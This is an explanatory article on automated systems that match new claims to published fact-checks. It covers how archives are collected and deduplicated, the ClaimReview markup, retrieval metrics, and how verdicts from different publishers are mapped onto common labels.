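# Automated systems that match new claims to published fact-checks: design, coverage and limits

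## What a fact-check matching system does

A fact-check matching system is a search tool for claims that fact-checkers have already examined. A user enters a statement from a post, speech or forwarded message, and the system returns published articles about the same statement, with their verdicts. The statement is the query, and the collection of articles the system searches is the index. Researchers call this task claim matching, or previously fact-checked claim retrieval.

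A fact-check is an article in which a fact-checking organisation takes a claim, sets out the evidence and gives a verdict, such as "false" or "missing context". A typical subject is a Facebook post from March 2020 that advised taking "a few sips of water every 15 minutes" to wash any coronavirus in the mouth into the stomach, where the acid would kill it. In *Drinking water does not prevent coronavirus infection*, written for the American site PolitiFact, Funke (2020) found no evidence that sipping water prevents infection, explained how the virus spreads, listed the sources and rated the claim False.

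Most organisations that do this work are small. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries and 70 languages for the Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism centre at Duke University. The number is falling slowly. In 2025, more than 30 projects stopped and 10 started. Of the 141 organisations that answered the survey for the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) report *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 60.3% were non-profits and 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees. The IFCN certifies fact-checkers against a code of principles that requires signatories to disclose their funding, ownership and methods, and to document each fact-check well enough for others to replicate it.

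### Why an archive of old verdicts helps

A careful check can take hours, and false claims come back. Quelle, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, grouped about 250,000 fact-checks in 95 languages by similarity of meaning. Fact-checkers had examined more than 21,000 of the claims (11.7%) at least twice, and a third of these repeated claims appeared in more than one language.

Singh, Bontcheva and Scarton (2021), in *The False COVID-19 Narratives That Keep Being Debunked*, found a similar rate in 10,381 fact-checks about COVID-19 from 2020. About 10.3% came out after a different organisation had already dealt with a similar claim, and in more than half of those cases no earlier fact-check existed in the same language. In March 2020, for example, a Spanish organisation debunked the belief that alkaline food eliminates the coronavirus. Indonesian and American organisations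 debunked it about a month later, a Turkish one in September and a Brazilian one in December.

Politicians also repeat false claims. *Combating Repeated Lies* analysed 1,204 political fact-checks by the Spanish organisation Newtral and found that 24.8% of the false statements were repeated, four times each on average.

The first two figures count repeated fact-checks, so they leave out rumours that returned but that nobody checked again. The real rate of return may well be higher. In the COVID-19 data, Singh and colleagues found 884 matching pairs in which the two fact-checks appeared within a week of each other. Much of the duplication therefore comes from several newsrooms checking the same rumour within a few days, and an archive can save them work only if it adds new fact-checks almost immediately.

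### Matching and automated verification

Claim matching finds a verdict that a person has already reached and published, whereas in automated verification, software gathers evidence and decides for itself whether the claim is true. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes both as steps in one process. Someone first decides whether a claim merits checking, then looks for earlier fact-checks of it, and only after that collects new evidence, reaches a verdict and writes the article.

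The same language model can match a claim to existing fact-checks or judge whether the claim is true. In *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2025), language models were given a social media post and a fact-checked claim, and had to answer only whether the claim was relevant to the post, not whether the post was true.

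A matching system leaves the verdict to the fact-checker, so a reader can see who reached it, when, and from which sources, and can complain to a named organisation if it is wrong. But the system can't provide a verdict on a claim nobody has checked, and it passes on any mistake or outdated finding in the original article.

Verification software can check a new claim if evidence about it exists. However, Shaar, Babulkov and colleagues (2020) judged in *That is a Known Lie* that automatic verdicts were not credible enough to journalists to be of much use in a live interview. Six years later, Struß and colleagues still describe numerical claims as harder for language models than other claims, and machine-written fact-checks as considerably worse than those by experts. Such judgements go out of date quickly as models improve, but the difference in who is responsible for the verdict is more durable.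 Most fact-checkers expect to keep that responsibility. In the IFCN survey, 73% thought AI would play a supporting role in their work over the next three years, while 5.8% thought it would take the lead.

### One claim through the whole chain

The advice about sipping water is a good example because it changed as it spread. On 30 January 2020, the Philippine health secretary, Francisco Duque, told the public to drink a lot of water and keep the throat moist so the virus would not attach to it. VERA Files published *Duque's statement that 'moist throat' can prevent COVID-19 contradicts WHO advisory* (2020) two weeks later. By the end of February, a Facebook post in the Philippines credited the 15-minute schedule to "Japanese doctors treating COVID-19 cases". The Irish news site The Journal cited a BBC report that users had shared an Arabic version more than 250,000 times. In the Philippines,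 Rappler received a voice recording with much the same advice.

The query given to a matching system can also be an audio recording, such as one a reader sent PolitiFact on 23 March 2020. In it, a woman reads out ten tips, translated from Spanish, including "Take a sip of warm water every 20 minutes".

The system would need to have already collected the earlier fact-checks. Besides the PolitiFact and VERA Files articles, at least two more existed by then. On 13 March, the British organisation Full Fact had published *Holding your breath is not an indicator* (2020), about a post that combined the water advice with a supposed breathing test for infection. A day later, the Indian site BOOM published *Drinking Water Every 15 Minutes Does Not Prevent Coronavirus Infection* (2020), which it had taken from the French news agency AFP.

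The system next classifies the verdicts, which the four articles word differently. PolitiFact's verdict is the single word "False", while Full Fact's is a sentence that begins "This is incorrect". AFP's text on the BOOM page describes the claim as misleading, but BOOM's own label on the same page is "False". An index has to convert these verdicts to one scale. CIMPLE Explorer, a search site built at the French research institute EURECOM, lists the BOOM article as "not credible".

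Before searching, software must turn the audio into text and separate the water tip from the other nine. The tip shares the words "water", "every" and "minutes" with the PolitiFact article, but it gives a different interval, specifies warm water, and leaves out the stomach acid and the Japanese doctors. The system ranks every entry in the index by how well it matches the tip and keeps the best candidates.

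A person or a program then judges whether each candidate checks the same claim. Most people would say the PolitiFact article does, since evidence that sipping water does not prevent infection refutes the claim under either schedule. Duque's statement is harder to judge because it recommends water against the virus but gives a different explanation and no schedule.

Last, the system shows the verdict, the fact-checking organisation, the date and a link. Funke (2020) did all this by hand in *Audio shared on Facebook Messenger spreads false information about coronavirus prevention*, noting under the water tip that PolitiFact had already rated a similar claim False. To check the message's warning that the virus survives for up to nine days on metal, Funke consulted laboratory studies and noted that the science was far from settled. A matching system can return a verdict based on unsettled science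 years later, so the reader needs the date as much as the rating.

### Where these systems came from

The first step was a format that computers could read. In 2015 Glenn Kessler, the fact-checker at *The Washington Post*, suggested that Google highlight fact-checks in its search results. People from Google, the Duke Reporters' Lab and the web-standards organisation Schema.org then developed ClaimReview, a set of tags that identify the claim and the verdict on a fact-check's web page, according to *A better ClaimReview to grow a global fact-check database* (Lim, 2019). (Shapiro and Baumgartner, writing for Google in *New Source of ClaimReview Markup for Data Commons Feed*, date the standard to early 2016.) The tags were meant for search engines, but they also produced a database, which held about 24,000 fact-checks by April 2019.

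Early tools searched such collections by topic or name. ClaimsKG, a 2019 research database of 28,000 claims, could find every claim that mentioned a given person or phrase. Google's Fact Check Explorer searched pages with ClaimReview tags in a similar way, but Shaar and colleagues reported in 2020 that it could not handle a long claim as a query. In 2017, Hassan and colleagues had included matching in their plan for an automated fact-checking system, but they gave little detail and did not test it.

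Shaar and colleagues defined matching new claims to published fact-checks as a research task in its own right. Given a claim worth checking and a set of claims with verdicts, the system must rank every claim that helps to verify the new one, or a part of it, above every claim that does not. The definition deliberately includes claims that help to verify the new one without saying the same thing. For example, the sentence "Hillary wants to give amnesty", from a 2016 presidential debate, was matched to a PolitiFact article about whether Hillary Clinton wanted open borders. The researchers did not try to formally define a good match. For the debates and speeches, they relied on PolitiFact's own links from new statements to old fact-checks, which gave them 768 pairs, 614 for training their models and 154 for testing them, and 16,636 claims to search. In a sample of 100 pairs, 48 were worded too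 differently for simple text comparison to match them.

The collections have since grown. Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025, *SemEval-2025 Task 7*) assembled 272,447 fact-checked claims for the part of a research competition in which the post and fact-check could be in different languages.

### Measuring a search, with five fact-checks

Most current systems compare texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. A language model computes an embedding for the query and for each fact-check, and the system calculates how close the query's embedding is to each of the others.

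Suppose an index holds five articles. Three are the PolitiFact, Full Fact and BOOM articles about sipping water. The other two cover related but different claims. Full Fact's *Drinking and gargling water will not cure the new coronavirus* is about water as a treatment for people already infected, and AFP's *World Health Organization refutes viral claims* is about the breathing test. The query is the tip from the audio message. The scores below are invented, with 1 as the closest possible fit.

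| Score | Fact-check | Subject | Same claim as the query? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | Funke, for PolitiFact | Sipping water to prevent infection | Yes |
| 0.84 | Full Fact | Drinking and gargling water as a cure | No |
| 0.82 | BOOM | Water every 15 minutes, on Japanese doctors' advice | Yes |
| 0.71 | Full Fact | Breathing test, and drinking water | Yes |
| 0.55 | AFP | Breathing test | No |

Precision is the share of returned matches that are correct. Recall is the share of existing correct matches that the system returns. If the system returns everything that scores above 0.80, the user gets three articles, two of them correct, so precision is two thirds. The index contains three correct articles, so recall is also two thirds. With a threshold of 0.90, the system returns only the PolitiFact article, so precision rises to 100% and recall drops to one third. With a threshold of 0.50, it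 returns all five articles, so recall is 100% and precision is 60%. Whoever runs the system has to choose a threshold, and none in this example gives a perfect score on both measures.

Research papers often report a simpler figure, success@10, which is the share of queries for which at least one correct fact-check is among the first ten results:

success@10 = queries with a correct fact-check in the first ten results ÷ all queries

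With only five articles in the index, success@10 would always be 100% for queries that have a match, so the toy example uses success@1, which checks only the first result. If the right article comes first for three out of four queries, success@1 is 0.75. Success@10 counts a query as a success whether one of its ten results is right or all ten are.

### Three groups of users and the errors they can bear

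Fact-checkers want to know whether a colleague has already checked a claim. They read the candidate matches themselves, so they can reject a wrong one in a few seconds, while a missed one can lead to hours of repeated work. Recall therefore matters more to them than precision, and a list of ten or twenty results is manageable. A journalist in the middle of a live interview needs a list short enough to skim, and Shaar and colleagues suggest three to five results. The search is also harder in debates and interviews because people often do not put a claim into one clear sentence, a problem that *The Role of Context in Detecting Previously Fact-Checked Claims* (2021) addresses.

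Social media platforms can use matching to find further copies of a claim and attach a warning to them. They have too many matches for people to read each one first, and a wrong match puts a "false" label on an accurate post. In February 2020 the World Health Organization's Philippine office tweeted that drinking water "does not prevent coronavirus infection". That sentence shares nearly all its words with the water rumour, so a platform that relied on similarity alone could label the correction as false. Platforms therefore need high precision, even if they miss some copies of a rumour.

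Members of the public usually ask about one message and look at the first result or two. Wrong results are more likely to mislead them than a fact-checker, because many will read the verdict but not the article under it. For example, someone who asks about sipping water and gets "False" from an article about breathing tests has the right answer only by luck. An empty result means only that the system found no fact-check, but a worried reader can easily take it to mean that the message is true.

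## Collecting the fact-checks

Before anyone can search an index of fact-checks, its builders have to decide which publishers to trust, find their articles, pick out the claim in each one, remove duplicates and keep their copies up to date. Users see only a claim, a verdict and a link, and have to assume that the three belong together.

### Which organisations to admit

The simplest rule is to accept only organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, but this would probably leave out more than half of the world's fact-checkers. The 141 respondents to the network's survey made up 77.5% of its signatories, so it had about 182 in total. Ryan's census lists 437 projects, though the two counting methods differ somewhat.

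The list is also slow to include new fact-checkers. The IFCN received a record 61 applications in 2023 and stopped taking new ones while it worked through them, according to the Nigerian fact-checker Dubawa. It began accepting applications again in January 2024.

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) keeps a second list. Its *European Code of Standards for Independent Fact-Checking Organisations* has rules on method, impartiality, funding and corrections, and members have to renew their status. *FACTors* (2025), a dataset of 118,112 claims from English-language fact-checks, includes 39 organisations that are active signatories of either code. Restricting a collection to active members means that when an organisation closes, its whole archive drops out of the index, including articles it published while certified. Recording whether the publisher was a member when the article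 appeared is safer.

At the other extreme, a system could accept every page that has ClaimReview tags. Google describes ClaimReview as an open ecosystem in which any publisher can add the tags. *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models* used a copy of the public ClaimReview feed with fact-checks from 454 web domains. Eight of them supplied 73% of the articles, while 266 supplied only one each. Some of those 266 may be good newsrooms that tried the tags once, but it is hard to judge a publisher from a single article.

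Google shows fact-checks only from sites that meet its own rules, which are set out in *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data*. A site must have several pages tagged with ClaimReview, refer to primary sources, and have either a corrections policy or a way to report errors. It must also attribute each claim to someone outside the site. Campaigns, parties and elected officials are not eligible. The same rules apply to Google's Fact Check Explorer.

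Imitation fact-checkers are the best reason to be strict about which sources to include. In April 2025, Russia's foreign ministry unveiled the Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN), whose initials differ from the IFCN's by one letter. Euronews (2025) wrote that the site may look like a legitimate fact-checker. According to *Fact check* (2025) from the German broadcaster DW, GFCN's founders are the Russian state news agency TASS and an organisation called ANO Dialog. Moscow's information technology department founded ANO Dialog in 2019, according to the European Digital Media Observatory's *Putin's new plan to undermine fact checking*. The EU sanctioned ANO Dialog in 2023 for spreading disinformation and running War on Fakes, an earlier site of the same kind. DFRLab's *How Russia employs fake fact-checking in its disinformation arsenal* (2022) explains that an outlet posing as an apolitical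 fact-checker gains the authority people give to real ones.

GFCN articles look like fact-checks, so their faults appear only on close reading. One cited a 2024 EU opinion survey as showing very low Romanian support for EU policy on Ukraine, but DW checked the survey and found significantly higher support. Rosauro, writing for the Brazilian fact-checker Lupa, described a GFCN article that criticized a newspaper for calling an explosion an attack, which the newspaper had never done. The network was still active in September 2026, when Lenta.ru's *В Ассоциации фактчекинга назвали причину фейковых новостей о России в европейских СМИ* (2026) quoted one of its experts on fake news about Russia in the European media.

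No check of a page's format would keep such a site out. A reasonable compromise is to accept IFCN and EFCSN members automatically and have a person review every other publisher. Users should be able to see the resulting list of publishers. Google already requires sites that aggregate fact-checks to publish a list of their sources.

### What a ClaimReview record contains

A ClaimReview record is a short block of text in a web page's code, which readers do not see. For PolitiFact's article about sipping water, a simplified record could look like this:

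```
{
  "@type": "ClaimReview",
  "url": "(address of the PolitiFact article)",
  "author": { "@type": "Organization", "name": "PolitiFact" },
  "claimReviewed": "Sipping water every 15 minutes prevents coronavirus infection",
  "itemReviewed": {
    "@type": "Claim",
    "author": { "@type": "Person", "name": "A Facebook user" },
    "datePublished": "2020-03",
    "appearance": { "@type": "CreativeWork", "url": "(address of the post)" }
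  },
  "reviewRating": { "@type": "Rating", "alternateName": "False" }
}
```

| Field | Content | Google's rule |
|---|---|---|
| claimReviewed | Short summary of the claim, ideally under 75 characters | Required |
| reviewRating, alternateName | The verdict in words | Required |
| url | Address of the full fact-check | Required |
| author | The fact-checking organisation | Recommended |
| itemReviewed, author | Whoever made the claim | Recommended |
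| itemReviewed, datePublished | When the claim was made or began to circulate | Recommended |
| itemReviewed, appearance | A post or page that contains the claim | Recommended |

The rating can also include a number and the two ends of its scale. Google tells publishers that do not use numbers to leave these fields blank.

Several details of the format cause trouble for collectors. The word "author" is used for both the fact-checker and the source of the claim, so a program that reads the wrong one will attribute a hoax to PolitiFact. The only date in Google's list of fields is the date of the claim, but readers also need the date of the verdict. Full Fact's *Basic Usage of Claim Review* notes that Google often makes limited use of the wider Schema.org standard. That standard has a field for the article's date, but a publisher that fills in only the fields Google lists will omit it.

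The claim field contains the fact-checker's summary, which may share few words with the original post. One article can also cover several claims. Funke's article on the audio message covered a list of health tips, and a collector that stores one claim per page would lose most of them. *FACTors* has 118,112 claims from 117,993 articles, so almost every article contributes only one.

### Tags, feeds and crawlers

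Publishers can write the tags into their own pages or fill in Google's web form. Google stores the entries from the form with Data Commons, a public data project, which releases them as a feed. Programs can also request records through Google's API and filter them by publisher or language.

The Duke Reporters' Lab offers a ready-made dataset called Fact-Check Insights, which it updates daily and gives to researchers for free. By June 2024 the dataset held more than 240,000 claims, all from tags. Marcin Sawiński, a researcher in Poznań whose team is building a tool to detect false information, told Ryan that using this data instead of crawling websites had greatly reduced the team's workload.

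Publishers tagged about 38,000 articles in the first five months of 2025, down from about 40,500 in the same months of 2024. An index that relies on tags therefore has to take in roughly 250 articles a day to stay current, which is manageable for a computer.

Collecting fact-checks by their tags misses publishers that never add them, and those publishers have had less reason to start since Google withdrew fact-check snippets from its search results in 2025. A crawler can collect untagged articles by visiting each publisher's site, following the links and copying what it needs from the pages, but it has to identify which part of each page is the claim.

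### The collection by Quelle and colleagues

For their study of repeated claims, Quelle and colleagues collected 54,150 fact-checks from Google's data. Many IFCN members were missing from that data, so they collected another 262,439 by crawling the members' own websites.

Google's data and the crawl cover different periods, so the ratio of about one to five between their totals does not measure Google's coverage. In the combined collection, the monthly total is around 4,000 before March 2020, 7,000 from then until March 2022, and 1,000 afterwards. Quelle and colleagues attribute these changes to how the two sources overlap in time, and they limited their analysis to the two middle years.

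Many of the crawled pages had no tags, or had tags with empty fields. To find the claim, the researchers used a simple rule:

1. If the claimReviewed field contains any text, use that text unchanged.
2. If it is empty, use the headline, provided its length is within two standard deviations of the average claimReviewed entry. If the headline fails this test, try the description.
3. If both are too long, discard the fact-check.

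If claims averaged 100 characters with a standard deviation of 40 (invented figures), a headline of up to 180 characters would pass.

The rule checks only length, so it can reverse the meaning of a fact-check. PolitiFact's headline is "Drinking water does not prevent coronavirus infection". If the page had no tags, the rule would accept that headline as the claim, and the index would store a true statement with the verdict "False". Someone who searched for the water rumour would then read, in effect, that drinking water does prevent infection. This error probably did little damage for Quelle and colleagues, because they were grouping fact-checks by similarity, and a negated headline is still similar to other versions of the claim. In a search tool, however, it gives the user the wrong answer. The builders can avoid it by recording where each claim text came from and never displaying a headline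 as the claim.

Next, the researchers removed words that were not part of any claim. Fact-checkers often begin a headline with a label such as "Fact-Check:" or "Verificamos" (Spanish and Portuguese for "we check"). To find these labels, the team counted sequences of three to six tokens (words or parts of words) on each website, reviewed those that appeared suspiciously often, and deleted 84 phrases. Such labels can make two unrelated claims from the same publisher look more alike than they are. Other unwanted text, such as fragments of a page's code, can also remain.

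The researchers removed duplicates in three stages. First, where two entries were identical, they kept the earlier one. They then repeated the comparison without punctuation or capital letters, which caught articles republished with small fixes. Finally, they compared embeddings made with LaBSE, a language model that covers 109 languages. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If two fact-checks scored above 0.95 and came from the same website or author, they removed one.

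Limiting this last step to a single website or author is important because it keeps both articles when two organisations check the same rumour. The second verdict is independent evidence, and the study was counting such repeats. But the rule as described has no time limit. If a publisher checks a claim in 2020 and again in 2022 with better evidence, the two entries may well score above 0.95, and the rule will then remove one of them. A search tool should keep the newer one, or both with their dates.

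Publishers' names were often missing as well, so the researchers followed each link to its final address and used the domain to identify the publisher. This works for most sites but credits republished articles to the wrong organisation. For example, an AFP article about drinking water every 15 minutes, which BOOM republished, would be credited to BOOM.

The two sources add up to 316,589 records. Cleaning removed about a fifth of them as unusable or redundant, leaving 251,590. The version that Quelle and colleagues published in a journal in 2025 has 264,487 records. The team checked the cleaning in four rounds, in which people looked at 100 groups of similar claims and judged whether the two least similar claims in each group were the same. The first three rounds showed that the text needed more preparation.

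Comparing texts would matter less if records shared identifiers. *Enriching Claim Reviews* (2021), about Full Fact's experience with the tags, recommended links to Wikidata, a public database that gives people, places and topics permanent numbers. Schema.org already had fields for this, but they help only if publishers fill them in consistently.

### MultiClaim and its links to posts

*Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Retrieval* (Pikuliak, Srba and colleagues, 2023) presents MultiClaim, a dataset of fact-checks and the social media posts they address. It has 205,751 fact-checks from 142 organisations, including most of the articles listed in Google's Fact Check Explorer and articles from major sources that the Explorer lacked, such as the American site Snopes.

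Their crawler uses Selenium, which controls a web browser, so that pages built in the browser load completely. Beautiful Soup then extracts the text from each page's code. The researchers dropped claims shorter than ten characters and merged fact-checks with identical claims. They also set aside about 6,000 fact-checks whose missing claims they could not fill in.

Merging fact-checks of the same claim makes the list of results tidier, but unless the merged entry keeps every link, users can no longer see whether different organisations reached the same verdict. In *FACTors*, more than one organisation examined 2,977 of the claims, in 7,327 separate entries. Reducing each of these claims to one entry would remove 4,350 entries, or 3.7% of the dataset.

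Pikuliak and colleagues found the posts in two ways. Some ClaimReview records link to the post that was checked, and the researchers followed those links to Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. They also searched the text of fact-checks for links to Facebook and Instagram posts. These posts often carried a platform warning that linked to a fact-check, and the researchers recorded each such pair. In both cases, a professional fact-checker had connected the post to the fact-check. They collected 28,092 posts and 31,305 pairs of posts and fact-checks.

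To see how reliable the pairs were, three of the researchers read 100 of them. In 87, the text of the post made the claim that the fact-check examined. In the other 13, the claim depended on a picture or video, which a collection of text does not include, so the mismatch was not a mistake by fact-checkers or platforms.

The same dataset would be hard to build today. The warnings came from Meta's fact-checking programme, which Meta ended in the United States in 2025, and the researchers collected the Twitter posts through an interface that was public at the time.

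### Collecting whole articles and images

The missing pictures are one reason to collect more than the claim and the verdict. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that queries Google's API for each publisher and language, then visits every article and saves the full text with its images, captions and videos. Because each site arranges its pages differently, the team wrote a separate program, called an adapter, for each organisation.

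The resulting dataset is much smaller than MultiClaim, with 5,170 French claims from 2014 to 2025 and 3,555 German claims from 2017 to 2023. AFP's French service published about 41% of the French claims. The researchers used a language model to sort the claims by content. About three quarters concerned text alone, while around 17% of the French claims and 18% of the German ones involved an image or video. A system that stores only the claim sentence may not have enough information to recognise those images or videos when a user submits them.

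Adapters can also break when a publisher redesigns its site. They may return an empty article or the wrong block of text, and nobody notices unless the software checks for sudden changes in the length or number of articles. A user who searches for a claim fact-checked during that period gets no result, just as if nobody had checked it.

### Corrections and dead links

Fact-checkers sometimes correct their articles after publication, so a copy made on the day of publication can contain errors that have since been fixed. An earlier version of DW's article on the GFCN, for example, got the name of ANO Dialog wrong, and DW added a dated correction at the bottom. An index that had copied only the earlier version would still have the wrong name, and it would also have missed any change to the verdict.

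An entry in Google's web form overrides the tags on the publisher's page wherever Google shows the fact-check, but it does not change the page. If a publisher uses the form to change "False" to "Missing context", a system that reads Google's data gets the new verdict, while a crawler that reads the page's tags gets the old one. Publishers can also delete their records through Google's API, so a collector that only adds records will keep some that the publisher has withdrawn.

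To catch changes, a system should fetch every article again at regular intervals, compare it with the stored copy, and record when it last did so. If the tags and the article disagree, a person should read the article. Google's rules forbid such disagreements, but they govern only what Google displays, so the disagreements can remain on the publisher's page.

Links to fact-checks also stop working. The fact-checking projects that closed in 2025 included Logically Facts, based in Ireland, which had lost its income from Meta and TikTok. If a closed organisation's website goes offline, the index still contains the verdict, but readers can no longer see the evidence for it. Collectors can prevent this by saving an archived copy of each fact-check when they add it to the index, if the publisher allows it.

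Posts are even more likely to disappear, because platforms remove some of them after a fact-check. Many fact-checkers therefore save posts with an archiving service, and Pikuliak and colleagues took text from these saved copies too. MediaVault, an archive run by the Duke Reporters' Lab, gives fact-checkers a public link to the saved post, so readers can see the claim without sending traffic to the post's author.

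### Copyright and terms of service

Almost all fact-checks are free to read. In the International Fact-Checking Network survey, 96.4% of organisations had no paywall on any of them. Permission to copy is less clear. Only 35.8% said they allowed open distribution of their content, while 24.8% required permission or payment and 30.7% had no formal policy. When asked whether they blocked AI companies' crawlers, 14.6% said yes, 62.8% said no, and 22.6% were not sure. The absence of a block is therefore weak evidence of what a publisher would agree to.

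Researchers have dealt with this by publishing less than they collect. MultiClaim includes the claim, title, date and link of each fact-check but leaves out the article to avoid violating copyright. Quelle and colleagues released their data as *Datasets for the paper* (2024), with links, dates, verdicts, languages and embeddings. Hüsünbeyi and colleagues acknowledge that they collected material without explicit rights to use it, and share links in place of the articles and videos. They rely on the research exemption in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but that exemption concerns personal data, and copyright has separate exceptions for research.

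When Pikuliak and colleagues built MultiClaim, the terms of Facebook and Instagram did not allow automated collection of posts. The team admitted that they might be breaking those terms and argued that research on disinformation was in the public interest. To limit the harm, they took only posts that anyone could see without logging in, left out the posts' addresses, and gave access only to researchers. They did not ask users for consent, but offered them a way to have their posts removed.

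A public search tool has less justification for copying so much, particularly if a company runs it for profit. It also needs less, since the claim, verdict, publisher, date and link are enough for a useful result. Publishers that use Google's form have already released most of that information for others to use. It is safer to ask publishers for permission before copying full articles and images.

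## Putting different verdicts on one scale

An index with verdicts from many publishers usually converts them to a short common list of labels, so that users can filter the results and quickly see whether the verdicts support a claim. Every conversion discards part of what the fact-checker wrote, and a careless one can reverse the verdict.

### Why verdicts resist merging

PolitiFact has six ratings: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire, for claims that are both false and ridiculous. *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker gives one Pinocchio for shading the facts and up to four for "whoppers". Snopes has five steps from True to False, plus labels such as Miscaptioned, Satire, Scam and Outdated. Full Fact and the Italian site Pagella Politica write their verdicts in one or more sentences. *Show Me the Work* (2025), an interview study of fact-checkers, notes that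 a sentence can specify which parts of a claim are true and which are false.

Some of these labels measure how false a claim is, while others name what is wrong with it. A photograph labelled "miscaptioned" can be genuine, and a post labelled "missing context" can be accurate in every word. "Satire" describes the author's intention, and "unproven" describes the evidence. Anyone who puts all these labels on a scale from true to false has to decide for themselves how false "missing context" is.

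Publishers also differ in how often they use the middle of the scale. In the German data that Hüsünbeyi and colleagues converted to common labels, about 37% of verdicts from the newsroom Correctiv were partly true, compared with less than 1% of those from AFP's German service. This may be because the two choose different claims. Whatever the reason, filtering that collection for partly true claims will return mostly Correctiv articles.

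### Why the numbers do not help

The optional number in a ClaimReview record looks easier to merge than the text. *Untrue.News* (2020), a paper about a search engine for false stories, gives the scale as 1 for False, 2 for Mostly false, 3 for Half true, 4 for Mostly true and 5 for True. Not all publishers follow it, however. Since a record can also state the two ends of its scale, a program could try to convert every rating to a number between 0 and 1:

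converted rating = (rating − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

The text of a verdict is a better starting point than its number, because the formula can give the same words different values. On the five-step scale, False becomes 0 and Half true becomes 0.5, but if a publisher numbers PolitiFact's six ratings from 1 for Pants on Fire to 6 for True, they become 0.2 and 0.6. More Pinocchios mean a less accurate claim, so four out of four would become 1, the value for True. The formula also assumes that all steps are equally large, and it has no value for Satire.

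### Tables, classifiers and language models

The simplest way to put verdicts on one scale is a hand-made table that matches each publisher's verdicts to common labels. *FACTors* reviewed every distinct verdict shorter than five words and found 68 that could easily be assigned to one of six labels. These covered 72,309 of the 118,112 fact-checks. A table gives the same answer every time, and anyone can inspect and correct it. It needs regular upkeep, because publishers invent new labels and may define the same word differently. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) consulted the publishers' definitions where necessary.

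Tables cannot handle verdicts written as sentences, so some researchers add rules that search for particular words. Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, labelled a claim false if the verdict contained "false" or "scam". They labelled it true if the verdict contained "correct", after filtering out "not correct". Such rules can easily misclassify verdicts. Full Fact's verdict on the water rumour begins "This is incorrect", and a program that searches for "correct" without checking for whole words would record it as true. A verdict that began "This is not false, but" would count as false. Even with careful rules, 32% of the 20,871 verdicts fitted neither true nor false. People find such sentences easier to classify. Three coders who sorted them into four categories for Yang, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Fact-Checking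 Tools Helpful?*, largely agreed with one another.

A classifier can learn the conversion from examples. The *FACTors* team trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the fact-checks whose verdicts their table had already converted, then used it to label the other 45,803. It correctly labelled 84.9% of the examples held back for testing. The team reviewed the 1,564 lowest-confidence labels. If the error rate was the same outside the test, about 6,900 of the new labels were wrong, and the review caught less than a quarter of them. The real error rate may be higher, because the model was trained on articles with short, clear verdicts and then labelled the rest.

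Large language models can read the whole article and give reasons for a label. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTaS*, a test set for automated fact-checking, averaged the scores of four such models. The models scored up to four properties separately, each from −1 to 1:

- whether the picture or video is authentic
- whether the post presents it in the right context
- whether the claim is true
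- whether the claim leaves out crucial context

The overall score is the lowest of the last three. A genuine photograph of a flood with the wrong country in the caption would score high for authenticity but low for context, so its overall score would be low. Unlike a single label, the record shows what kind of fault the fact-checker found.

Rothermel and colleagues compared the overall scores with human ratings for 204 claims. The models matched people on 97.5% of claims when the scale had three steps (negative, uncertain and positive), but on 69.1% when it had seven. The models therefore usually placed verdicts on the correct side of the scale, but were much less reliable about the degree. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

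A language model may also replace the fact-checker's verdict with its own opinion of the claim. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset labelled by people, told annotators to match the article's judgement as closely as possible to avoid the same risk. A sensible system would use a table for short verdicts and language models for verdicts written as sentences, and ask a person to decide when the models disagree.

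### What the label schemes keep and lose

ClaimsKG, the research database from 2019, has four labels: True, False, Mixture and Other. They are easy to display, but Other covers everything from satire to unproven rumours. X-Fact, a collection of 31,189 claims in 25 languages, has seven ratings, so it preserves more differences in degree. Saju and colleagues extended X-Fact's mapping tables to newer claims and used five labels (False, Mostly False, Partly False/Misleading, Mostly True and True), none of which suits a claim that nobody can verify.

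MultiFC, another research dataset, keeps each publisher's own labels. Its creators did not try to harmonise them because doing so was too difficult, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021). Keeping the original labels avoids conversion errors, but users cannot filter by verdict across publishers.

Different schemes convert PolitiFact's "Half True" to different verdicts. *DeClarE* (2018) counts it as true, so 52% of the PolitiFact claims in that study count as true. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) counts it as false, and Saju and colleagues put it under "Partly False/Misleading". *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) converts it to "Not Clear".

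The last of these studies sorted 214,646 ClaimReview claims into 76.3% False, 19.4% Not Clear and 4.3% True. It counted "Misleading" as False but "Missing Context" as Not Clear, although the two labels can describe the same fault. Any estimate of the share of fact-checked claims that are false depends on choices like these.

The next table converts eight real verdicts to ClaimsKG's four labels. Several of the choices are debatable, particularly those for "Misleading" and "Three Pinocchios".

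| Original verdict | Publisher | Common label | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pants on Fire | PolitiFact | False | The claim is also ridiculous |
| Half True | PolitiFact | Mixture | The claim is partly accurate but has important omissions |
| Three Pinocchios | *The Washington Post* | False | How serious the falsehood is |
| Miscaptioned | Snopes | False | The picture may be genuine |
| Satire | Snopes | Other | The author meant it as a joke |
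| Unproven | Snopes | Other | The evidence may still arrive |
| Misleading | Logically | Mixture | The claim may be literally true |
| "This is incorrect", with an explanation | Full Fact | False | What exactly is wrong |

"Satire" and "Unproven" end up with the same label, though a reader would respond to them very differently.

### The reversal error

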